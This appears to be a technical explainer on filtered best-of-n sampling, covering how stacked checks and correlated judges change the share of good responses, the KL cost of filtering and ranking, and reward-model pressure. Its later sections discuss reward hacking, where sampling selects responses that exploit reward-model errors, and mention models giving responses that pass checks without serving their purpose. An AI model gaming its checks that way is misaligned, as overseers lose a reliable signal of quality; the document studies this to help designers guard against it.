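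If half the responses are good, and each check independently passes 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, then each check triples the odds that a surviving response is good. One check raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, so 75% of survivors are good. Four checks raise them to 81:1, or 98.8%, and seven are enough for 99.9%. The number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the target odds, so stacking seems to require very few checks. A check that passes good and bad responses at the same rate doesn't change the odds, however many responses it rejects.

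The true-accept rate also matters. A check that rejects half of the good responses lowers the odds that a surviving response is good, unless it also rejects at least half of the bad ones. Drawing replacements doesn't undo this, because the replacements go through the same check.

Independent mistakes also affect p. In the example, each check passes 60% of responses, so the product rule predicts that 13% will pass all four. The actual figure is 33%, because good responses tend to pass every check and bad ones tend to fail several. For any two checks with independent mistakes, the joint pass rate exceeds the product by

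$$g(1-g)(t_1-f_1)(t_2-f_2)$$

which is positive whenever both checks favour good responses. Several judges that assess the same quality therefore can't be informative, independent in their mistakes and independent in their passes all at once. A length limit and a ban on digits can easily have independent passes, because they test different things.

Model judges can have high false-accept rates. Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o as a judge with exact rule-based checks on prompts with five instructions. By the rules, 57.4% of responses followed every instruction, but the judge passed 81.5%. It must therefore have passed at least 57% of the faulty responses, so its ratio can't have been higher than about 1.8. GPT-4o is an old model, and it judged without worked examples, so a current judge should do better. Still, at a ratio of 1.8, it would take twelve checks with independent mistakes to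 match the 99.9% that seven checks reach in the example above.

### Why later checks add less

Two runs of the same judge, or two judges trained on similar data, are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose half of the bad responses contain an obvious error, which a judge accepts with probability 0.1, and half contain a subtle one, which it accepts with probability 0.9. The first check accepts half of the bad responses, and 90% of those contain a subtle error. A second check of the same kind then accepts 82% of the bad responses that reach it, and a third accepts 89%. If the checks never reject a good response, the first doubles the odds that an accepted response is good, the second multiplies them by 1.22 and the third by 1.12. Together, the three checks improve the odds by a factor of 2.7, compared with 8 if their mistakes were independent.

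Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. Each bad response has its own false-accept rate f, and given that rate, the checks accept or reject it independently. A bad response passes k checks with probability f^k, so the share of bad responses that pass all k is the average of f^k over the base model's errors. If no check rejects a good response,

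$$\text{odds after }k\text{ checks}=\frac{g}{1-g}\times\frac{1}{\mathbb E[f^k]}$$

The odds law is the special case in which every error has the same f. If f varies, each check improves the odds by a smaller factor than the one before, because the remaining errors are increasingly those with a high f, so the law is exact for the first check but overestimates the improvement from every later one.

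When the number of checks k is large, the share of bad responses that survive depends on the errors that a check almost always misses, those with f close to 1. If the density of f near 1 is proportional to (1 − f)^(b−1), this share shrinks in proportion to k^(−b), which is a power law rather than an exponential. The mathematics is the same as for coverage, with f in place of 1 − p.

Han gives figures for two cases, both starting with equal numbers of good and bad responses. The average false-accept rate and the correlation between two verdicts on the same bad response are both 0.3. In the first case, the checks never reject a good response. In the second, they accept good responses two-thirds of the time on average, but some are much more likely to pass than others. The table gives the percentage of survivors that are good.

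| Checks | No false rejections: odds law | No false rejections: correlated | With false rejections: odds law | With false rejections: correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 83.2 | 75.1 |
| 3 | 97.4 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 77.6 |
| 5 | 99.8 | 95.3 | 98.2 | 78.7 |
| 10 | 99.9994 | 98.2 | 99.97 | 75.1 |

With no false rejections, five checks leave 4.7% of survivors bad, about 20 times the share that the odds law predicts. With ten checks, the share is about 3,000 times the prediction. A designer who measured one check accurately and extrapolated would not see this discrepancy coming, because the two columns match in the first row.

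False rejections have a larger effect. The good share peaks at 78.7% with five checks and then declines, to 62.3% with twenty. After five checks, the bad responses that remain are ones the checks almost always accept, while the good responses still have a fair chance of failing the next check, so more checks remove good responses faster than bad ones. In Han's example, getting one response that passes every check takes about 9 draws with five checks and about 120 with twenty, roughly 13 times as many.

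Extra checks eventually help if good responses that nearly always pass are more common than bad ones that nearly always pass, and otherwise they eventually harm. A check's average ratio t/f isn't enough to tell which group is larger. In the example the ratio is 2.2, which guarantees only that the first check helps.

Han remarks that if the system keeps generating until a response passes, false rejections require extra draws but don't reduce accuracy. This conflicts with the paper's formula for the second case. Retrying eventually produces a response that passes, but that response has the same distribution as any other passing response, so its chance of being good is still the one in the table.

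A blind spot shared by all the judges also limits how much filtering can help. If the same fraction s of bad responses passes every check, no number of checks can improve the odds that a surviving response is good by more than a factor of 1/s. For example, if half the responses are good at the start and the blind spot covers 10% of the bad ones, at most 91% of survivors can be good, even if the checks reject no good responses.

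All of this evidence is theoretical or synthetic. Han simulated 4,000 responses, fitted the theory to eight verdicts on each, and predicted a good share of 95.4% after five checks, compared with a true value of 95.3%. This shows that the fitting method can recover a known answer, but not that the errors of real language models follow the assumed distribution.

Han describes how to measure the correlation. The designer collects wrong responses from the base model itself, since errors from another source may be easier to catch, and runs the judge on each one at least twice. Two verdicts per response are enough to estimate the correlation, but estimating the ceiling takes far more. In the simulations, it was hard to tell from five verdicts per response whether a judge always accepted certain errors or accepted them 97% of the time, although the ceiling was 91% in the first case and 100% in the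 second. The difference became clear at 50 verdicts per response.

The theory best fits repeated runs of one judge, or several judges with similar weaknesses. The checks in a stack of a length limit, a format rule, a content filter and a factual judge differ more, so one might easily catch an error that another misses. This is why Han advises that, once the correlation is high, a check that uses a different model family or outside evidence is worth more than another run of the same judge. For example, running a program can expose a bug that every judge would miss when reading the code.

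### How correlated real judges are

Switching to a different model family may help less than expected. Han cites Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which found that a panel of nine frontier judges from seven model families supplied about as much information as two independent votes. Adding judges or combining their votes more cleverly didn't close the gap. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, the standard formula for the effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), would give a correlation ρ of about 0.44. That is higher than the 0.3 in Han's tables, but the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Kohli's judges vote, whereas a filter requires every judge to accept, and what matters for a filter is the correlation on bad responses in particular.

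A model that checks its own output is a more extreme case. Han also cites a 2025 study by Tsui of 14 open models, which missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. A self-check that accepted every good response and 64.5% of bad ones would multiply the odds that a response is good by only 1.55. Running it again would probably add even less.

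Neither study measured a full stack of accept-or-reject checks on fresh samples, so the size of the effect in filtered best-of-n is uncertain. But both give reason not to assume by default that model judges are independent. The evidence suggests that rule-based checks are closer to independent, since Vasileva found mostly weak correlations between constraints once the model and the number of constraints were fixed. It is reasonable to start by assuming that the product rule and the odds law are least reliable for the judges in a stack, and that a second judge adds much less than the first.

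### Do more draws make the survivors worse?

For any one prompt, they don't. The good share among survivors is gt/(gt + (1 − g)f), and the pool size N doesn't appear in it. If 80% of survivors are good in a pool of 10, then 80% are good on average in a pool of 10,000. The larger pool holds more bad survivors, but also more good ones. (Which of them the reward model then ranks first is a different matter.)

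Across many prompts, a larger pool makes the returned answers worse on average, because it produces survivors on hard prompts where a smaller pool would have produced none. On those prompts g is low, so a larger share of the survivors are bad. This happens even though the expected share of bad survivors on any single prompt stays the same.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this in 2024 with two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the check, but counted a program as correct only if it also passed the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests. A program that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones was a false accept. They used at least 200 samples per problem for each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

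Weaker models produced false accepts at higher rates. For several models, the share of correct programs among those that passed the original tests was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. No amount of resampling could bring those models up to that accuracy, because drawing more programs does not change the share of accepted ones that are wrong. Much of the effect came from programming problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ problems, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

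Stroebl and colleagues then allowed each model up to K attempts per problem and returned the first program that passed. A correct program earned 1 point, a false accept lost a chosen number of points, and no answer scored zero. With a penalty of 4 points, the best K was 5 or lower for all four models in the main comparison, even though the score did not count computation. The best K was higher for some models when the penalty was small, since their false-accept rate rose only slowly with more attempts.

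Their theoretical model explains why the later attempts are worse. It has two types of prompt, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Easy prompts make up 58% of the total, and the model solves them with probability 0.87 per attempt. On the other 42%, the probability is 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. Bayes' rule gives the good share among accepted programs for each type:

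$$\text{easy: }\frac{0.87}{0.87+0.13\times0.25}=0.96,\qquad \text{hard: }\frac{0.13}{0.13+0.87\times0.25}=0.37$$

The tests are equally strict on both types of prompt, with a t/f ratio of 4. But on hard prompts, wrong programs outnumber correct ones by almost seven to one before the tests run, so most of the programs that pass are still wrong.

With one attempt per prompt, the system answers 67% of prompts, and 84% of those answers are correct. With unlimited attempts, it answers every prompt, and 72% of the answers are correct. The share of all prompts answered correctly therefore rises from 56% to 72%, while the share answered wrongly rises from 11% to 28%. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, two attempts are best, because by the third attempt an answer that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. Each rejection makes it more likely that the prompt is hard,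 and that probability rises from 42% at the start to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two.

The same reasoning applies to a fixed pool. Under these figures, a pool of 64 would contain about 58 survivors on an easy prompt and 22 on a hard one, so the system would rank and return something in both cases. But when few responses pass, the prompt is probably hard, and there is more reason to doubt the survivors than when nearly everything passes.

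These experiments used models that are now at least two generations old, on short problems with human-written tests. The tests never rejected a correct program, because the experimenters excluded the few problems where that seemed to happen. Later work supports parts of the argument on newer models. Vasileva's five-attempt experiment found the same split between prompts a model usually gets right and those it keeps failing, and the empty code blocks show that current models also produce responses that pass a check without serving its purpose. The comparison between weak and strong models is less settled. Han cites a 2025 finding by Zhou and colleagues that errors become harder to detect as the model making them gets stronger. A better base model would then make fewer mistakes, but its checks would catch a smaller share of them. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while f rises from 0.1 to 0.4, with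 t fixed at 1, the share of good responses among survivors stays at 91%.

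## How far do filtering and ranking move the output from the base model?

Filtering moves the output away from the base model by a KL divergence that can be calculated exactly and depends only on the acceptance rate p. Ranking adds further divergence, which depends mainly on how many responses survive the checks. In a pool of fixed size, stricter checks increase the divergence from filtering but reduce the divergence from ranking, because fewer responses survive to be ranked.

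### What the checks cost

Let π(y) be the probability that the base model gives response y. Filtering removes every response that fails and scales up the rest until their probabilities sum to 1. The passing responses have a total probability of p, so each one becomes 1/p times as likely:

$$\pi_{\text{pass}}(y)=\begin{cases}\pi(y)/p & \text{if } y \text{ passes}\\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ fails}\end{cases}$$

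Every response the method can return has the same ratio, 1/p, so the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pass}}\,\|\,\pi)=\ln\frac1p$$

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives the same result for taking the first sample that lands in any chosen subset. In the running example, with p = 0.252, the checks cost 1.38 nats. If the checks are independent, their costs add:

$$\ln\frac1p=\ln\frac1{r_1}+\ln\frac1{r_2}+\cdots+\ln\frac1{r_k}$$

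The length limit then adds 0.11 nats of divergence from the base model, the format rule 0.22, the content filter 0.36 and the factual-support judge 0.69. If the checks are correlated, each one adds log(1/pass rate), where the pass rate is measured on the responses that passed the earlier checks, so a redundant check adds nothing. The four overlapping checks on tidy and rambling responses add 0.85 nats together, whereas the product rule gives 1.43.

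A check that accepts half of all responses produces a divergence of 0.69 nats from the base model even if it accepts the worse half, because divergence doesn't measure quality.

The formula also assumes that a check always gives the same verdict on the same response, which is often false of model judges. Suppose the checks accept response y with probability a(y). Its probability after filtering is π(y)a(y)/p, so the ratio is a(y)/p, and the divergence is

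$$\ln\frac1p-\mathbb E\left[\ln\frac1{a(y)}\right]$$

where the average is over the returned responses. A check that flips a coin doubles the number of draws without moving the output at all. For a less extreme case, take a judge that accepts 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, when half of the responses are good. Its pass rate is 0.6, which would cost 0.51 nats with fixed verdicts. If the verdicts are random within each group, the cost is only 0.13 nats. The formulas below assume fixed verdicts, so with noisy judges they give upper bounds.

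### Why nothing that always passes is closer

Many distributions never return a failing response. A system could memorize one passing answer and always give it, for example. But the filtered distribution is the closest of them all to the base model, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove in a few lines. Let ρ be any distribution that always passes. For every response it can return,

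$$\ln\frac{\rho(y)}{\pi(y)}=\ln\frac{\rho(y)}{\pi_{\text{pass}}(y)}+\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{pass}}(y)}{\pi(y)}=\ln\frac{\rho(y)}{\pi_{\text{pass}}(y)}+\ln\frac1p$$

Averaging over ρ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pass}})+\ln\frac1p$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the total is at least ln(1/p), and it equals ln(1/p) only if ρ is the filtered distribution.

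In a toy model from *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), three responses pass the filter, with base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. Their total, p, is 0.5, so filtering moves the output 0.69 nats from the base model. Always returning the first response moves it ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The extra 1.61 nats is ln 5, because the first response has a probability of one fifth among those that pass.

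Filtering stays closest to the base model because it doesn't change the relative odds of the responses that pass. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the base model is 100 times more likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than in Africa. If both sentences pass the checks, the ratio is still 100 to 1 after filtering.

Other ways of enforcing a rule can change these odds. A designer could keep a model from writing a forbidden word by blocking that word at each step of generation. Kim and colleagues use the example of "malaria". A model that has already written that mosquitoes are raising the risk of something must then finish the sentence some other way. Filtering makes such openings rarer, because many responses that begin that way contain the word and are rejected. Blocking therefore satisfies the rule but usually moves the output further from the base model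 than filtering does.

Dymetman shows that when a model is trained on a pass-or-fail reward with a KL penalty, the ideal solution approaches the filtered distribution as the penalty shrinks to zero. But real models can't represent that solution exactly, and Dymetman argues that a small penalty then pushes them towards a few passing responses. Sampling responses and discarding the failures avoids this problem. Korbak, Perez and Buckley describe this method in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) as the simplest way to get samples that meet a requirement without retraining the model.

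A designer can estimate the cost of the checks without knowing p. Beirami and colleagues prove that if the first survivor arrives on draw M, then the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of ln(1/p), with a value of zero if M is 1. The term 1/i appears in the sum only if the first i draws all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^i, so the average of the sum is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^i}{i}=-\ln\bigl(1-(1-p)\bigr)=\ln\frac1p$$

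One run gives a very noisy estimate, but averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, even if every prompt has a different p.

### What ranking costs

To find the cost of plain best-of-n, replace each response's score with its rank u, the fraction of the base model's responses that score lower. If no single response has a noticeable probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random draw. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

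$$w(u)=n\,u^{\,n-1}$$

The base density is 1 everywhere, so w(u) is also the ratio of the two probabilities. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the same formula for the responses themselves. With n = 64, the top-ranked response becomes 64 times as likely, and a response at the median is almost never selected.

The divergence is the average of ln w(u) over winners:

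$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n\,u^{\,n-1}\ln u\;du$$

Integration by parts shows that the integral equals −1/n, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-64 therefore moves the output 3.17 nats from the base model, measured by KL divergence, and best-of-16 moves it 1.84 nats. Taking a random response from the top 1/n of the distribution would move it exactly ln n nats, by the formula for filtering. Best-of-n moves it almost 1 nat less when n is large, because the best of the n samples often falls below the top 1/n. With n = 64, this happens 36% of the time.

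### When the best-of-n formula is too high

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound, and that the true value can be far lower. In their simplest example, a model has two possible outputs, each with probability 1/2, and the reward model prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 2^(−n). As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better output, and the divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps rising with n, even though the output distribution has practically stopped changing.

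The derivation above fails here because many of the draws are identical. Once the best possible response is in the pool, drawing it again changes nothing. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base model's most likely response. For n = 64 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. δ is usually small enough for a paragraph of free text, but may not be for a short factual answer. When they tested Gemma 9B, a small Google model, on prompts such as one asking for the capital of France, the formula was already noticeably too high at about 20 samples.

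Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives the same bound differently. One can simulate best-of-n by drawing n random numbers, taking the largest and converting it into a response. The divergence between the distribution of the largest number and that of a single draw is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. Converting numbers into responses can only lose information, so it cannot increase the divergence. If the conversion is reversible, with a continuous range of scores and a different score for every response, the formula is also exact for the responses.

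For a more accurate figure, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses ε, the base model's probability of the response that best-of-n returned:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\left[\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}+(n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon)\right]+\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\bigr)\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

This estimate is close to the usual formula when nε is tiny, and close to ln(1/ε) when nε is large, which is the divergence from the base model if that response were always returned. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average estimate is never below the true divergence. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests found no counterexample.

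Filtering makes every passing response 1/p times as likely, so repeated responses are more common among the survivors. The error when ranking m survivors is therefore at most 2m(m − 1)δ/p. In the running example this is about 1,900δ, which is still negligible for long responses. If the checks leave only a few possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", the formula will greatly overestimate how far ranking moves the output.

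### Adding the two costs

Under the fixed-survivor rule, the system returns the best of m independent draws from the filtered distribution. Call the resulting distribution ρ. It always passes, so the identity from the proof above applies:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pass}})+\ln\frac1p$$

The remaining divergence on the right compares the best of m draws with a single draw, both from the filtered distribution. That is ordinary best-of-m with a different base model. Substituting its formula gives the total:

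$$\mathrm{KL}=\underbrace{\ln\frac1p}_{\text{checks}}+\underbrace{\ln m-\frac{m-1}{m}}_{\text{ranking}}$$

With p = 0.252 and m = 16, the checks move the output 1.38 nats from the base model and ranking adds 1.84, for a total of 3.21 after rounding. Stricter checks raise the total, but ranking still adds the same amount because m stays at 16.

### The total for a fixed pool

The number of survivors in a fixed pool is random, so the formula for m survivors doesn't apply directly, but the gated reward makes the calculation possible. Let q = 1 − p, and place all the base model's responses on a line from 0 to 1 in order of gated reward. The failures fill the stretch from 0 to q, in any order because they all tie. The passing responses fill the rest, from the lowest reward score to the highest. The position v of a random draw from the base model is uniform on this line.

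All N draws fall below a position v with probability v^N, so for v above q the highest draw has density Nv^(N−1). The pool has no survivors with probability q^N. Given at least one survivor, the density of the winner's position is therefore

$$w(v)=\frac{N\,v^{\,N-1}}{1-q^N},\qquad q\le v\le 1$$

The base density is 1, so the divergence is again the average of ln w(v) over winners:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln N-\ln(1-q^N)+(N-1)\,\mathbb E[\ln v]$$

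Integration by parts gives the remaining average:

$$\mathbb E[\ln v]=\frac{1}{1-q^N}\int_q^1 N v^{\,N-1}\ln v\;dv=-\frac1N+\frac{q^N\ln(1/q)}{1-q^N}$$

Substituting this into the line before gives the total for the prompts that the system answers:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}-\ln(1-q^N)+\frac{(N-1)\,q^N\ln(1/q)}{1-q^N}$$

The last two terms contain q^N, the chance of an empty pool. When that chance is small, both terms are close to zero and the total is about the same as for plain best-of-N. In the running example, q^N is less than one in 100 million, so the total is 3.17 nats, the same as for best-of-64 with no checks. The checks account for 1.38 nats and ranking for 1.80 (these sum to 3.18 because of rounding).

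If plenty of responses pass, adding checks to a fixed pool does not move the output further from the base model, but the checks then cause part of the shift that ranking by reward would otherwise cause alone. With 64 draws and no checks, the chosen response is typically in about the top sixty-fourth by reward score. If the checks pass a quarter of responses, the chosen one is typically in about the top sixteenth of that quarter, which is still about a sixty-fourth of all responses.

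The table shows how the split changes with p, in nats. The last column gives the total for exactly 16 survivors.

| p | Average survivors in a pool of 64 | Checks | Ranking, pool of 64 | Total, pool of 64 | Total, 16 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.69 | 2.48 | 3.17 | 2.53 |
| 0.252 | 16 | 1.38 | 1.80 | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 3.00 | 0.34 | 3.34 | 4.83 |
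| 0.02 | 1.3 | 3.91 | 0.06 | 3.98 | 5.75 |
| 0.004 | 0.26 | 5.52 | 0.003 | 5.52 | 7.36 |

With a pool of 64, the total shift from the base model barely changes as the acceptance rate p falls, until few responses pass the filter. The shift then rises towards ln(1/p), because the base model rarely gives a response that passes. At p = 0.004, ranking adds almost nothing to the shift, since most of the pools that yield an answer contain only one response that passed.

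The average p hides how differently filtering and ranking affect easy and hard prompts. In the earlier mix (p = 0.5 and p = 0.004), ranking adds 2.48 nats on the easy half and almost none on the hard half, so no prompt gets the 1.80 nats that the average p of 0.252 suggests. Filtering adds an average of 3.11 nats over the two halves, more than twice the 1.38 that the average p implies.

At p = 0.252, ranking adds 1.80 nats of divergence in a pool of 64, where about 16 responses survive on average, and 1.84 nats when exactly 16 survive. About half of this gap arises because the survivor count varies in the pool of 64, and having fewer survivors lowers the divergence by more than having equally many extra raises it. The rest arises because the divergence is measured on the output averaged over all survivor counts, and this averaging brings the output closer to the filtered distribution. The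 winner also beats slightly fewer passing responses on average, 93.9% instead of 94.1%.

### When survivors are rare

When p is small and N is large, the formula becomes simpler because the survivor count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, with mean u = Np. Let s be the winner's rank among all passing responses, from 0 for the lowest-scored to 1 for the highest.

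The number of survivors that rank above s is also Poisson, with mean u(1 − s), so the chance that there are none is e^(−u(1−s)). That includes the chance of an empty pool, e^(−u). Subtracting the empty pools and dividing by the chance of at least one survivor gives

$$P(\text{winner's rank}\le s)=\frac{e^{-u(1-s)}-e^{-u}}{1-e^{-u}}=\frac{e^{us}-1}{e^{u}-1}$$

Differentiating gives the density:

$$\frac{u\,e^{us}}{e^{u}-1}$$

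This is an exponential tilt with rate u, meaning that each response's probability among those that pass is multiplied by e^(us) and then rescaled. The ranking cost is the average of the log density:

$$\ln u-1+\frac{u}{e^u-1}-\ln(1-e^{-u})$$

At u = 1 this is 0.04 nats, and the winner beats 58% of passing responses on average, compared with 50% for a random survivor. The approximation is already good for a pool of 64 with p = 0.02, where it gives 0.066 nats and the exact value is 0.065.

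The exponential tilt achieves the highest possible average reward for a given KL divergence, with reward measured here by rank. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that sampling directly from the tilt is impractical because it would require summing over every possible continuation of a text. They propose an approximation called Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, generates that many responses and returns the one with the highest score.

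Best-of-Poisson resembles a filtered pool with rare survivors, but the two handle zero differently. Best-of-Poisson adds 1 to every count so that there is always a response to return. A filtered pool leaves the counts alone and abstains when the count is zero. For Best-of-Poisson, the chance that the winner's rank is at most x is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^j}{j!}\,x^{\,j+1}=x\,e^{-\mu(1-x)}$$

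and differentiating gives the density that Khalaf and colleagues report, (μx + 1)e^(μ(x−1)). The extra factor of μx + 1 means that this is not quite an exponential tilt. Their numerical comparison puts its divergence at most 0.007 nats above that of a tilt with the same average reward, so the difference hardly matters in practice. Still, redrawing the Poisson number whenever it is zero, instead of adding 1, would remove the gap entirely.

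The tilt is optimal only with respect to the reward model's ranking, so if that ranking is bad, the tilt follows it efficiently. This optimality doesn't establish whether the ranking part of the divergence also measures how hard the system exploits the reward model's errors.

### Why D nats take about e^D samples

Filtering alone moves the output D = ln(1/p) nats from the base model, where p is the acceptance rate, so the average number of draws per survivor is 1/p = e^D. For best-of-n with large n, D is about ln n − 1, so n is about e^(D+1). The same rule holds for a filtered pool with many survivors. Each extra nat multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7, and ten times as many draws add 2.3 nats. OpenAI calculates that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats, a distance that its reinforcement-learning runs typically reached.

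Whatever rule the system uses to choose from the pool, its output distribution diverges from the base model's by at most ln N. The system can return a response only if the base model has generated it, and a response with probability π(y) under the base model appears among N draws with probability at most Nπ(y). The system is therefore at most N times as likely as the base model to produce any given response. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about best-of-n. A finite sample budget limits the shift, but the limit rises as the budget grows.

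The limit also holds when the number of draws is random, with the average number of draws per answer in place of N. This explains how a pool of 64 can produce a shift of 5.52 nats at p = 0.004, although ln 64 is 4.16. The system abstains on 77% of such pools, so it uses an average of 283 draws per answer, which puts the limit at ln 283, or 5.65 nats.

The exponential link also holds for tasks other than picking one response. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, study how to estimate an average under one distribution using samples from another, weighting each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities. They prove that about e^D samples are necessary and sufficient if the log of that ratio stays close to its average, D. For filtering, the log ratio is ln(1/p) for every passing response, so it doesn't vary.

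"About" allows for a sizeable constant factor. A pool of 1/p draws contains one survivor on average, but when p is small it is empty about 37% of the time. Estimating p accurately takes many more draws. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) sharpen the earlier result with an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. For plain sampling of an event whose probability shrinks towards zero, the relative error of the estimate vanishes only if Np, the expected number of survivors, grows without limit.

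The rule can fail badly if D is all that one knows about the target. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, study how many base samples a system needs to choose from so that its pick follows a target distribution to within an error of ε. They measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. In the worst case, the system needs about e^(D/ε) samples, which is far more than e^D when ε is small.

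For example, suppose a target matches the base model 90% of the time and otherwise returns a response from a set whose base probability is e^(−50). Its divergence from the base model is only 4.7 nats, which suggests that about 110 samples would be enough, but the base model would need around 10^21 draws to produce one response from that set. The divergence is small because it averages the log ratios, and most of the target's responses have ratios near 1 while only a few have enormous ones.

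Filtering and ranking cannot produce a target like this. Filtering multiplies the probability of every passing response by exactly e^D. Best-of-n never multiplies a response's probability by more than n, and n is less than e times e^D when the formula for the divergence of best-of-n holds.

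## Does drawing more samples put more pressure on the reward model?

Drawing more samples puts more pressure on the reward model if the checks stay the same. Doubling the number of samples doubles the number that pass on average, so the reward model selects from more responses. But if the designer draws more samples only to make up for stricter checks, the reward model ranks about as many responses as before. Whether it is then easier to exploit depends on which responses pass the checks.

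### More chances to find a mistake

A reward model that scores nearly all responses accurately can still badly overrate a few, and each draw is another chance to produce one of those. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Two each have a probability of 0.49 under the base model. Their true qualities are 0.9 and 0.6, and the reward model scores them 0.62 and 0.48. The third has a probability of 0.02 and a true quality of 0.4, but a spurious feature raises its score to 0.64, the highest of the three.

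Best-of-n returns the third response, which is overrated, whenever the pool contains it. A single draw has an average quality of 0.74. The average peaks at 0.84 with four draws, which usually include the best response and rarely the overrated one. With 64 draws it falls to 0.54, because 73% of pools that size contain the overrated response. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the general point that how likely best-of-n is to find a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability under the base model and on the number of draws.

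Experiments differ on whether drawing more samples leads to reward hacking. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the scores of a robot's chosen actions kept rising as the number of candidates increased from 5 to 50, while their true reward fell. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) found that reward hacking was rare among 2,300 passing attempts by language-model agents and no more common under best-of-N.

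There is a simple reply to the worry. In filtered best-of-n, the reward model ranks only the survivors, so an overrated response that fails a check can't win, and the number that matters is m rather than N. A formula from Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, makes this precise. They describe a reward model by a curve Q(u), the average true quality of the responses at score rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The average quality that best-of-n returns depends only on n and this curve. For m survivors, the same formula is

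$$V(m)=\int_0^1 Q_{\text{pass}}(s)\,m\,s^{\,m-1}\,ds$$

where Q_pass is the curve among passing responses and s is the rank among them. N does not appear. The count m determines how far up the curve the selection reaches: the median winner outranks 95.8% of passing responses when m is 16, and 98.9% when m is 64. Gui and colleagues also prove that if the curve never falls, adding candidates never lowers the average quality.

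Choosing from 16 survivors of a pool of 10,000 puts no more pressure on the reward model than choosing from 16 survivors of a pool of 64, as long as Q_pass is the same in both cases. But if only 16 of 10,000 samples survive, the checks must have been much stricter, and stricter checks can change the curve.

### Three changes to the running example

The table applies the formulas from the last section to several combinations of checks and pool size. The last two columns give the chance that an overrated response like the one above reaches the reward model. This response makes up 2% of the base model's output and scores higher than any other. The first of the two columns is for the case where it passes the checks as often as other responses do, and the second is for the case where it always passes.

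| Checks and pool | Average survivors | Total KL (nats) | Ranking pressure (nats) | Overrated response ranked, if it passes at the usual rate | Overrated response ranked, if it always passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks, pool of 64 | 64 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 73% | 73% |
| p = 0.252, pool of 64 | 16 | 3.17 | 1.80 | 28% | 73% |
| p = 0.252, pool of 254 | 64 | 4.54 | 3.16 | 72% | 99% |
| p = 0.5, pool of 254 | 127 | 4.54 | 3.85 | 92% | 99% |
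| p = 0.05, pool of 254 | 13 | 4.54 | 1.55 | 22% | 99% |

Adding checks without drawing more samples reduces the ranking pressure on the reward model. For example, adding the four checks to plain best-of-64 cuts the number of responses to rank from 64 to about 16, and the ranking pressure from 3.17 to 1.80 nats.

If the designer then raises the pool to 254 responses to get back to 64 survivors, ranking pressure returns to 3.16 nats, almost exactly its value before the checks. (With exactly 64 survivors it would be 3.17.) The system now draws four times as many responses, but the reward model ranks no more of them than in plain best-of-64. The total KL divergence still rises, to 4.55 nats with exactly 64 survivors, because the output now has to pass the checks as well as score highly.

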